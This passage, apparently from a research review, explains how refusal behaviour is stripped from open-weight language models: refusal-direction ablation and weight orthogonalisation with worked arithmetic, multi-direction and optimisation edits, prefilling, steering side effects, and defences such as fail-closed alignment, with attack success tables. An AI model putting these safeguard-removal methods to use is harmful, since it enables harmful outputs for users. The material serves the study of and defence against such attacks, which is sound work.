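The arithmetic is easy to check in a made-up model whose residual stream has only three numbers. Suppose that two harmful prompts produce the activations (6, 0, 5) and (4, 2, 7), and two harmless prompts produce (1, 3, 2) and (3, −1, 2). Then:

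harmful average = (5, 1, 6)

harmless average = (2, 1, 2)

d = (5, 1, 6) − (2, 1, 2) = (3, 0, 4)

length of d = √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5

r = (3, 0, 4) ÷ 5 = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

Now take a new prompt with the activation x = (4, 7, 2):

r·x = 0.6 × 4 + 0 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 4

x' = (4, 7, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1.6, 7, −1.2)

The component along r is now zero, since 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × (−1.2) = 0.96 − 0.96 = 0. The components at right angles to r are unchanged. Along (0, 1, 0) and (0.8, 0, −0.6), which are at right angles to r and to each other, both x and x' have components of 7 and 2. The first and third entries changed, but the only information removed was the component of 4 along r. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, the other 4,095 dimensions would stay intact.

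Ablation also changes the activations for harmless prompts. In the example, the harmless average has a component of 2.8 along r (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2), which ablation sets to zero. This is why the condition on harmless prompts matters when choosing the vector. An attacker could instead subtract d from every activation, but that would push the harmless average's component along r to −2.2, well outside its usual range. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation disturbed the models' ordinary text prediction less than subtraction did.

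### Making the change permanent

Ablating activations requires software that steps in while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues showed that the same change can go into the weights. Every component that adds something to the residual stream does so through a matrix W, and the edit takes r out of each such matrix:

W' = W − r(r·W)

Here r·W is the row of dot products of r with each column of W. The edit applies to the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and to the output matrices of the attention and MLP parts of every layer. Some models also have a matrix that encodes token positions, or constant vectors called biases that a component adds to its output, and these need the same edit. The paper calls this weight orthogonalisation because it leaves every column of each matrix orthogonal (at right angles) to r.

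The edited model computes exactly what the original computes under ablation. To see why, let P(x) be x with its component along r removed. Then P(x + o) = P(x) + P(o) for any vectors x and o, and P leaves a vector unchanged if it has no component along r.

Suppose that the vector entering some component has no component along r. The component reads it, calculates some vector t, and adds the output o = Wt. Under ablation, the vector afterwards becomes:

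P(x + Wt) = P(x) + P(Wt) = x + Wt − r(r·Wt) = x + W't

The edited model computes the last expression, because it uses W' from the start. Both versions begin with the same vector, since the edit also covers the embedding. The first component therefore receives the same input in both, calculates the same t and passes on the same vector, and the same is true of every later component. The argument works only because each component's last step is a matrix multiplication.

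The three-number example gives the same result. Let the next component have a matrix W with the columns (0, 1, 5) and (5, 1, 0), and let it calculate t = (1, 2). The original W would add:

Wt = 1 × (0, 1, 5) + 2 × (5, 1, 0) = (10, 3, 5)

The dot products of r with the columns are 4 and 3, so the edit subtracts 4r from one column and 3r from the other. The columns of W' are then (−2.4, 1, 1.8) and (3.2, 1, −2.4), and the edited component adds:

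W't = 1 × (−2.4, 1, 1.8) + 2 × (3.2, 1, −2.4) = (4, 3, −3)

Adding this to the earlier x' = (1.6, 7, −1.2) gives (5.6, 10, −4.2). Ablation without the edit starts from x' + Wt = (11.6, 10, 3.8), whose component along r is 10. Subtracting 10r = (6, 0, 8) gives (5.6, 10, −4.2) again.

The edited model is an ordinary file of the same size and runs at the same speed in the same software. Making it requires a list of harmful questions, but no gradient computation or examples of harmful answers.

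### Does the direction control refusals?

The 13 models ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters and came from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Qwen and Yi learned refusal from example answers, while Gemma and the Llama models were also trained on preferences between answers.

To test whether the models need the direction to refuse, Arditi and colleagues ablated it and gave the models 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They scored the replies with a list of refusal phrases and with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. The unmodified models refused nearly all the instructions. After ablation, they refused far fewer, and the classifier marked most of their replies as unsafe.

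They also tested whether the direction is enough to cause refusals. They gave the models 100 harmless instructions and added the vector d to the activations, at the layer it came from and at all token positions. In the three-number example, this moves the harmless average (2, 1, 2) exactly onto the harmful average (5, 1, 6). The models started to refuse ordinary requests. In one example from the preview, Gemma 7B declined to list five books on machine learning because doing so "would be unethical and potentially harmful".

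The preview makes this result more convincing. For the published paper, the researchers kept only vectors that could also induce refusals, so it's no surprise that the ones they chose did so. In the preview, they chose each vector only for how well removing it stopped refusals, and adding it still caused them.

### Comparison with other attacks

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench*, a common test for comparing attacks. It has 510 harmful requests, 200 of them plain text requests with no extra context. The tested model gives its single most likely answer, up to 512 tokens long, and a trained classifier judges whether the answer does what the request asked. They fixed the length because scores from phrase matching could shift by up to 30% depending on how much text the model produced.

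Arditi and colleagues ran their edited Llama 2 and Qwen models on 159 of the plain requests. The table compares the results with GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a request. GCG can look for one string that works on many requests or a separate string for each. All figures are attack success rates in per cent, and the models kept their default system prompts unless otherwise marked in the heading.

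| Model | No attack | Edited weights | Edited weights, no system prompt | GCG, one string for many requests | GCG, one string per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 | 20.0 | 34.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 | 5.5 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 83.5 |
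| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 | not tested | not tested |

(The GCG figures seem to cover all 200 plain requests, since no whole number out of 159 rounds to 34.5%. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.)

On the two smaller Qwen models, a single edit worked about as well as a separate search for each request. The Llama 2 results depended heavily on the system prompt, the text a developer or operator puts at the start of the conversation. The edited 7B model answered 22.6% of the requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For the 70B model, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%.

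Llama 2's default system prompt instructs the model at length to be safe and avoid harmful content, while Qwen's says little more than that the model is a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the edit removes the trained habit of refusing but leaves the model able to follow instructions. The edited Llama 2 would then decline harmful requests because the system prompt tells it to.

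Studies of unedited models fit this explanation. In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a system prompt that stressed safety cut the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 7B fulfilled from 14% to 2%. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that such prompts shift the activations of all requests towards refusal, without clearly helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues' preview summarises this shift as running along a different direction from the one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If so, a vector computed from harmful and harmless prompts would miss much of the system prompt's effect, and so would an edit based on it. Nobody has shown that this happens in the edited Llama 2, but it would explain why the model's default prompt remains so effective after the edit.

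A system prompt doesn't protect against someone who holds the weights, because that person writes the template and can leave the prompt out. HarmBench's rule of keeping the default prompt makes sense for testing a hosted service, where the user can't change it, but for an attacker with the weights, the relevant success rates are those without a system prompt. Meta recommended dropping Llama 2's default prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests, according to a copy of Meta's update note on the Chinese code platform OpenI. Dropping the prompt is not enough by itself, because the unedited Llama 2 7B in *SORRY-Bench* still refused 86% of harmful requests without one.

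### The cost in money and ability

Arditi and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to remove refusals from a 70B model costs less than $5. Finding and choosing the direction took them about five minutes for models of up to 14 billion parameters, on a single graphics processor with 48 GB of memory, and about an hour for the larger models, on four of these processors. Editing the matrices afterwards takes one pass of simple arithmetic. Wallace and colleagues imagine an adversary with millions of dollars for computing, but $5 hardly limits even an amateur.

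Skill may have been a bigger barrier to removing refusals than cost. Before publishing, the team reasoned that the method added no new risk, because people could already remove refusals cheaply by fine-tuning. Nanda later wrote that he had misjudged the demand. Hobbyists adapted the method and called it abliteration, and by his count they had published about 5,000 models with that word in the name. He thinks it became popular because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because other people wrote libraries and tutorials for it. He still thinks that models without refusals would have been available anyway.

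The edit lowered the models' scores on standard tests only slightly. Arditi and colleagues ran the original and edited models on MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science), GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) and TruthfulQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the edit for the largest model in each family.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
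| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

On MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, some scores rose and others fell, and all but two of the changes were smaller than one percentage point. On TruthfulQA, all five scores fell, by 2.1 points on average.

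*TruthfulQA* (2021) tests for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers a model gives because people often give them. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, topics on which a chat model tends to be guarded. Arditi and colleagues think this overlap with refusal may explain the drop in the edited models' scores, and they note that removing refusals by fine-tuning also lowered TruthfulQA scores in earlier work. The edited models may have lost some caution that the benchmark rewards, or they may have become slightly more willing to repeat popular errors on any subject. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the loss would matter little to someone who wanted the model for knowledge or calculation.

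### What the direction represents

"Refusal direction" is a convenient label. In the preview, Arditi and colleagues say the vectors might represent harm or danger, or something with no plain meaning. Their method can't show which, because the models refuse nearly all the harmful prompts and answer nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages could reflect that a request is harmful, that a refusal is coming, or both.

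When the researchers ran the prompts through the base models, the direction from the matching chat model already separated harmful requests from harmless ones. They suggest that refusal training connects refusals to something the model learned in pretraining. That would favour the view that the direction represents harm rather than refusal, though base models sometimes refuse too.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, supports the other reading. They examined harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's message, these requests grouped by whether they were harmful. At the last template token before the reply, they grouped by whether the model refused. They computed a direction at each position, and adding either one to harmless requests produced refusals.

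To tell the two apart, they added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. A vector that made the model represent a harmless request as harmful should change its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while one that only pushed it towards refusing should not. The direction from the user's message tended to change the answer, and the direction from the template tokens mostly did not. Since Arditi and colleagues took their vectors from template tokens, those vectors probably reflect refusal more than harm.

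The evidence for a separate harm direction is still thin. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that, in a similar test, adding the harm direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's replies. An apparent effect on Llama 3.1 8B disappeared when the researchers used a stricter set-up with random vectors for comparison. They also found that the harm and refusal directions in OpenAI's gpt-oss were nearly at right angles, but that alone doesn't show that the model uses them separately.

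An attacker doesn't need to know what the vector means, but it matters whether one vector is always enough. Arditi and colleagues call their method a set of heuristics that is probably not the best available, and they present the result as proof that such a direction exists in the models they tested. None of those 13 models has more than 72 billion parameters or reasons at length before it answers, and the analysis of how adversarial suffixes suppress the direction covers only one model. In the preview, the researchers wrote that they were not certain the finding would hold for later models, which would be larger and might be trained differently. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, have since found different directions for different kinds of refusal.

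## Whether newer models resist the removal of refusal directions

Whether removing one direction still stops most refusals in newer models depends partly on how those models represent refusal.

### One direction or several

Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some of these concern safety, such as refusing hate speech or help with crimes. Others have nothing to do with harm, as when a request is incomplete, needs an ability the model lacks, or assumes the model has a body. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On Gemma 2 9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0.

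The directions nevertheless had much the same effect. Adding any of them to the activations of three models increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests at about the same rate. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model declined, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information. The researchers also broke the activations into components with sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. Many kinds of refusal shared a core of components, and each kind also had some of its own.

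A made-up example shows how directions can differ and still do the same job. Suppose that a model's activations have three numbers, and that it refuses whenever the first is high enough. The other two affect only the wording. Let the direction for refusals about crime be (1, 1, 0) and the one for incomplete requests be (1, 0, 1). Then:

cosine similarity = (1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1) ÷ (√2 × √2) = 0.5

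The two directions are 60 degrees apart, but adding either one raises the first number by 1, so both cause refusals equally well. Now take an incomplete request with the activation (1, 0, 1) and remove the crime direction from it:

(1, 0, 1) − ½ × (1, 1, 0) = (½, −½, 1)

The first number has only halved, so the model may still refuse. Removing the average of the two directions, (1, ½, ½), works better:

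(1, 0, 1) − 1 × (1, ½, ½) = (0, −½, ½)

The first number is now zero, and the model answers, although the activation still carries information about wording.

Joad and colleagues found that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of incomplete, ambiguous or impossible requests. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed every kind. Someone who wants harmful answers needs to remove only the safety direction and won't mind if the model still refuses incomplete questions.

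Other directions are harder to explain by a shared component. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradients to search for vectors that cause refusals when added and stop them when removed. They found cones, which are families of directions built from several basic directions at right angles to each other. But Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) point out in *SOM Directions are Better than One* that Wollschläger's team tested the directions by removing them one at a time. These tests show that removing any one of several directions can stop refusals, so an attacker needs to find only one of them.

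How well a model resists the removal of refusal directions depends more on how the directions combine than on how many there are. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) calls a model fail-open if it refuses only when several signals are all present, since removing any one of them then stops the refusal. In a fail-closed model, any one signal is enough to trigger refusal, so an attacker has to remove them all. Coalson and Hong removed a single direction from each of four ordinary chat models, and the attack success rate rose from 1–2.5% to 60–92%, so these models were fail-open regardless of how many refusal directions they had.

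Piras and colleagues found that removing several directions can work better than removing one. They used a self-organising map, an algorithm that spreads a grid of points over a cloud of data so that each point settles in its own region. They spread 16 points over the activations of 4,000 harmful prompts and subtracted the average harmless activation from each point, which gave 16 directions. They then searched for the set of two to seven directions whose removal stopped the most refusals. They proved that a map with one point settles close to the ordinary average, so their method extends the one Arditi and colleagues used. On 159 HarmBench requests, removing several directions instead of one raised the success rate from 15% to 88% on Llama 3 8B, from 39% to 96% on Gemma 2 9B, from 0% to 59% on Llama 2 7B and from 81% to 88% on Qwen 7B.

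The single-direction results in that comparison seem low. Coalson and Hong reached 92% on the same Llama 3 8B by removing one direction, using the same judge but some different requests. Piras and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues found for Llama 2 7B. They also tried up to 512 combinations of directions and scored each by its success, but did no comparable search for the single direction. The chosen directions were moderately or strongly aligned with each other and with the single direction, so removing several may mostly be a more thorough way of removing one shared component.

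### Models that reason before they refuse

A model that writes a chain of thought can settle on refusing at any point in it, so a direction taken from the end of the prompt might miss much of what determines whether the model refuses. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* using four open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 8B, and two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output).

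Researchers collected 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, had each model write five chains of thought per request, and generated five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers to the same request in general, so the chain affects whether the model refuses. They then took 32 requests for which the chain clearly made the difference, cut it off after each sentence, and had the model finish it ten times. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often settled the outcome. An opening that described someone asking for help with a crime led to refusals in all 15 continuations, while one that restated the same question as the model's own puzzle nearly always led to an answer. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome developed gradually.

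They found refusal directions by comparing requests that a model consistently refused with requests from the same collection that it consistently answered. They computed one direction from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the whole chain of thought. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score (from 0 for a refusal up to 1) after they removed each direction, on 24 requests that all four models normally refuse.

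| Model | Direction from the end of the prompt | Direction from the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Removing a refusal direction made all four models more compliant, but Yamaguchi and colleagues judge the method less reliable than on older chat models. The scores for gpt-oss-20b vary almost as much as they could for that average, which suggests that the model usually either answered in full or gave nothing useful. That would be only a small obstacle to an attacker who can retry. The figures come from few requests, and the researchers chose the best layer for each model on prompts from the same held-out set, which may overstate the attack's success. However, they scored unfinished answers as zero, which may understate it.

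A bigger difference from earlier results is how much the edit damaged the models. The edited reasoning models typically lost 5% to 30% of their scores on harmless reasoning tests, so a model that had scored 80% would drop to between 76% and 56%. In the older models, the edit changed most scores by less than one point. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models. Their selection rule may also have contributed, because they chose the layer that gave the most compliance while keeping most answers coherent and complete, whereas Arditi and colleagues rejected any direction whose removal noticeably changed predictions on harmless prompts. A stricter rule might have preserved more ability, but perhaps with more refusals.

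### Older and newer releases compared

The developer of a newer editing method has claimed that removing refusal directions "tends to be woefully inadequate" on the latest models. Young (2026) tested that claim in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the most direct comparison of model generations so far.

The newer method, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), records what selected weight matrices output on harmful and harmless prompts. It then adjusts each matrix by numerical optimisation, aiming to keep the outputs on harmless prompts unchanged and to move the outputs on harmful prompts towards the harmless ones. ARA doesn't look for a refusal direction. It can change each matrix in many more ways than removing a single direction would allow, so it needs no assumption about the shape of refusal. It also needs no examples of harmful answers.

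Young compared ARA with direction-based edits on five pairs of models. Each pair had an older and a newer release from the same family, published 9 to 23 months apart. The models in four pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth pair consisted of small Qwen models. Young tested three direction-based edits on every pair: the plain difference of averages, a refined version designed to do less collateral damage, and a variant of the self-organising map method. Young also tested a fourth on the small pair.

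A program tried 100 variants of each edit on each model. Young kept the variant that gave the fewest refusal phrases in response to 100 harmful prompts, among those whose predictions for the first token of answers to harmless prompts stayed close to the original model's (a KL divergence of at most 0.1). The selected models then answered 972 other harmful prompts, and a classifier called WildGuard marked which responses were refusals. The table gives the percentage of refusals for the older and then the newer model in each pair.

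| Pair | No edit | Direction-based edits, average | ARA | Most effective edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 31.3 → 42.1 | 6.1 → 40.4 | 3.9 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 61.4 → 66.1 | 26.6 → 0.6 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 21.5 → 58.3 | 13.3 → 10.8 | 3.6 → 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 14.5 → 13.2 | 4.9 → 4.2 | 3.7 → 4.0 |
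| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 24.8 → 42.1 | 4.7 → 18.9 | 4.7 → 18.0 |

After direction-based edits, the newer models kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older ones. After ARA, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more. Young had predicted that the newer model in each pair would keep more refusal under every method, and none of the four larger pairs fitted that prediction. The last column matters most to an attacker, who is free to try every method and keep the best result. In the newer models, the most effective edit left between 0.6% and 18% of refusals. (Picking the best edit after seeing the test results makes these figures slightly too favourable to the attacker.)

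Most of the differences between generations are too uncertain to rely on. Young ran each search only once on the larger models. On the small pair, a second run with a different random seed changed the refusal rate by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and ARA's apparent 14-point difference between the two models disappeared. Only the increase in the OLMo pair after direction-based edits was distinguishable from this noise under both of the study's statistical models. The differences also depended on the source of the prompts. The newer Gemma model kept 49 points more refusal than the older one on 200 requests for malicious code, but 7 points less on the 772 prompts from public benchmarks.

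Some of the newer models also refused more before they were edited. The unedited Mistral Small 3.2 refused 18 points more than its predecessor, but direction-based edits lowered both models to roughly the same level. The newer Qwen model refused more than the older one by about the same margin before and after direction-based edits.

The OLMo result is the best evidence that a newer release resists the removal of refusal directions. It also supports the claim about ARA, because ARA left only 10.8% of refusals on the newer model. The newer model may be more resistant because of how it learned to refuse. Young cites an experiment on a 1B OLMo 2 model in which training with more varied refusal openings made removing a single vector less effective, but does not check whether this explains the larger model's behaviour.

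A model's architecture can also protect it by accident. The weight edit is equivalent to removing the direction from the activations only if each component ends with a matrix multiplication. In the Gemma and OLMo models, a later step rescales each entry of the output by a learned amount before adding it to the residual stream. In the three-number example used earlier for the weight edit, the refusal direction was (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the edited component added (4, 3, −3), which has no component along it:

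0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0

If the model then doubles the first entry, the component adds (8, 3, −3), and part of the direction comes back:

0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × (−3) = 2.4

When Young corrected the refined single-direction edit for this effect, refusals fell on all four Gemma and OLMo models, by 19.9 points on Gemma 4. But the correction also lowered Gemma 4's average score on five ability tests to 21.4 points below the original model's. The newer OLMo model still kept 57 points more refusal than the older one, so the rescaling doesn't explain that gap.

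Testing a model's resistance with only one method can be misleading. The plain difference-of-averages edit left Gemma 4 refusing 90.1% of requests, slightly more than the original did, while ARA left it refusing just 0.6%. An auditor who tried only the first edit would have concluded that Gemma 4 was highly resistant.

All these figures measure resistance under a small, fixed budget, and a more determined attacker can reduce refusals further. On a single high-end graphics processor, a 100-trial search on the larger models took a median of 18 minutes for a direction-based edit and 81 minutes for ARA. Young also tested eight edited versions of the same models that other people had published. Four refused less often than the best version from the study's own searches. One version of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4% of requests, compared with 14.0% for the study's best version, and one of Olmo 3.1 32B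 refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Their average scores on the ability tests stayed within one point of the originals'.

When the edited versions of the larger models did not refuse, a second classifier labeled only about three quarters of their responses harmful. Young had no human ratings to check either classifier against. Young also switched off the models' reasoning and took one answer to each prompt, so the study does not show whether the damage that Yamaguchi and colleagues measured would appear in these newer models.

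### Training aimed at the attack

The models in those comparisons mostly had no special protection against the removal of a refusal direction. Several research groups have tried to add this protection through training. Some of their methods teach the model to refuse without the direction, and others make the direction harder to find.

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) belongs to the former group. During fine-tuning, it removes the refusal direction from the model's activations on harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse anyway. According to Young's review of earlier work, this cut the success rate of direction removal on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. A related method, DeepRefusal, removes the direction at random layers and tokens, and reportedly cut attack success by about 95%.

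Extended-refusal fine-tuning trains the model on longer refusals, which spreads the signal for refusing across many tokens. The same review reports that abliteration then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in untreated models. Abliteration usually relies on activations from a few tokens just before the answer begins, which may explain why it misses a signal spread over a longer text. An attacker who knew about the defence could collect activations from later in the answer.

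Decoy directions mislead the attacker about which direction to remove. The defender alters the model so that the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts points the wrong way. On Llama 3 8B, this cut the success rate of an automated weight edit from 88.7% to 18%. The defence depends on the attacker using that difference to find the direction, though, and ARA doesn't estimate a direction at all.

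Young's review does not say whether the attackers in these three lines of work adapted their methods to the defence, so the figures can be taken to show only how well a standard attack worked. Young recommends also testing defences built around the refusal direction against optimisation-based edits.

Coalson and Hong put some of these defences through a tougher test. They left out ReFAT because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its reported results. They did retest DeepRefusal, alongside a defence of their own, fail-closed alignment, which aims to give a model several refusal mechanisms that each work alone. Training proceeds in rounds:

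1. Use gradients to find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, and add it to a list.
2. Remove every direction on the list from the activations at once, and train the model to refuse harmful prompts in that state.
3. In the same training, keep the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original's, with nothing removed.

The training minimises the sum of two terms:

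loss = error on refusals with every listed direction removed + λ × KL( original model ‖ trained model ) on harmless prompts

They set λ, the weight on harmless behaviour, to 1. Each round forces the model to refuse in a way that doesn't depend on the directions already on the list. They ran up to ten rounds per model, with about 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless prompts.

They tested the defended models by removing refusal directions found with the usual difference of averages and with the gradient search. They seem to have computed both afresh on each defended model, which gives the attacker some room to adapt. Each cell in the table gives two attack success rates, first with the difference of averages and then with the gradient search.

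| Model | No defence | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5 / 63.5 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 1.5 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0 / 93.0 | 16.0 / 37.5 | 0.0 / 17.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0 / 93.0 | 0.0 / 22.0 | 0.0 / 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0 / 44.0 | 9.0 / 6.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

On Gemma 2 2B, DeepRefusal blocked nearly all attacks that used the difference of averages, but attacks that used gradient search succeeded on 22% of requests. Fail-closed alignment had an average attack success rate of 2.5% across all the tests, compared with 5.5% to 22.4% for the four other defences tested. Its weakest result was a 17% attack success rate on Llama 3 8B.

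Coalson and Hong also removed all ten of the directions found during training from the finished Llama 3 8B at once, which raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. In a training variant that removed just the newest direction in each round, the rate reached 97%. So the training created refusal mechanisms that work without the listed directions. The last five directions were barely active on any prompts, and they suspect that the later rounds pushed refusal into forms that a single direction can't represent. An edit such as ARA, which isn't limited to directions, would be a more demanding test.

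The defence makes models somewhat more likely to refuse harmless prompts. Across five models, the share they answered fell from about 95% to 88.5%, mostly because they refused more of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Average accuracy on general tests fell by about half a point.

Someone with the weights can still choose a different attack. Coalson and Hong also prefilled the models' answers with the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant reply. Averaged over five models, their training cut the success of this attack from 49.6% to 21.7%. But prefilling still worked on 83.5% to 87.5% of requests to Llama 3 8B, the model that kept refusing after they had removed ten directions.

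## Steering activations and changing a few weights

Directional ablation takes something out of a model's activations. An attacker can also put something in, by adding a vector while the model runs. Researchers call this steering:

x' = x + m × v

Here x is an activation in the residual stream, v is the steering vector and m sets the strength. A positive m moves the model towards whatever v represents, and a negative m moves it away. People usually steer at one layer, and the later layers process the shifted activations. Ablation, by contrast, is applied at every layer.

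The three-number example from earlier shows how the two methods differ. The refusal vector there was d = (3, 0, 4). Take two prompts with the activations (4, 7, 2) and (7, 7, 6), whose components along the refusal direction are 4 and 9. Steering with m = −1 subtracts d from both:

(4, 7, 2) − (3, 0, 4) = (1, 7, −2), with a component of −1

(7, 7, 6) − (3, 0, 4) = (4, 7, 2), with a component of 4

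Ablation turns both activations into (1.6, 7, −1.2), with a component of zero, which erases the difference between the prompts. Steering keeps that difference, so adding d back recovers the original activations. Both methods work only while software applies them, whereas an edit to the weights lasts until someone reloads the original file.

Steering shifts every prompt by the same amount, which probably explains why Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting d disturbed the models more than ablation did. In the example, m = −1 leaves the second prompt with a component of 4, which may still be enough for a refusal, and has already pushed the first below zero. A higher strength would deal with the second prompt but push the first further outside its usual range, where the model may start to write nonsense. One variant avoids this by moving every activation to the same chosen value t along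 a direction u of length 1:

x' = x + (t − u·x) × u

If t is zero, this is directional ablation.

### Steering towards harmless traits

Developers also steer models to change their style or output format without retraining. Several groups have tested whether this accidentally weakens refusals.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, built two steering vectors from harmless data and tried them on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. The first, meant to make the models more compliant, came from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with a short refusal and a short compliant opening. Without any jailbreak, this vector raised the attack success rate on 400 HarmBench requests from 2% to 38.5% for Llama 3 8B. That is not very surprising, since a vector that separates refusing from complying is probably close to a refusal direction.

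The other vector is a better test because it had no obvious connection to refusal. Xiong and colleagues computed it from requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a data format. It raised Llama 2 7B's share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%, and the attack success rate from 0% to 11.5%. They also ran an automated jailbreak that only sends prompts, which succeeded on 77% of requests to the unsteered model, 88.75% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering. An outsider with black-box access can therefore benefit from a change that the developer made for other reasons.

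Steering changed the models' next-token predictions most over the first few tokens of the answer, which fits Qi and colleagues' account of shallow refusal training. A model steered to begin with a curly bracket is less likely to begin with an apology. Xiong and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that about 60% of harmful prompts crossed into the harmless region under either vector. The plotting method distorts distances, so the 60% is only illustrative. In a preliminary test, Xiong and colleagues reduced the damage by including harmful prompts in the data for the compliance vector.

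Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, studied steering vectors for personality traits and opinions. They computed each vector from multiple-choice questions, as the model's average activation on answers that show the trait minus its average on answers that don't. They steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and sent them the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, with and without simple jailbreak prompts.

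Vectors for sycophancy and self-awareness generally made attacks more successful, while vectors for hostility to LGBTQ rights and for coordinating with other AIs made them less successful. Without a jailbreak prompt, most of the changes were under 15 percentage points. In one of the larger cases, a self-awareness vector raised the success rate on Qwen2.5 14B from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak prompt raised it to 80%. The vector for hostility to LGBTQ rights also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

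Li and colleagues found that a vector's effect depended closely on its angle to the refusal direction. Vectors pointing against that direction weakened refusals, and vectors pointing along it strengthened them. In every model except the 3B one, the angle explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects under one type of jailbreak prompt. Judging from the reported statistics, they tested only about nine vectors per model, but the pattern held in five models.

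Yet when Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part from the steering vectors, the average effect on attack success shrank by only 15% to 25% in those five models. If the overlap were the whole cause, the effect should have nearly vanished. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the removed part. The cosine similarity may also reflect something broader, such as whether a vector resembles agreeing or objecting.

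Steering a model's activations in random directions can weaken its refusals. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that this raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model. (These figures are from the later conference version. The range in the preprint was 2% to 27%.) Steering towards harmless concepts taken from a sparse autoencoder had a comparable effect.

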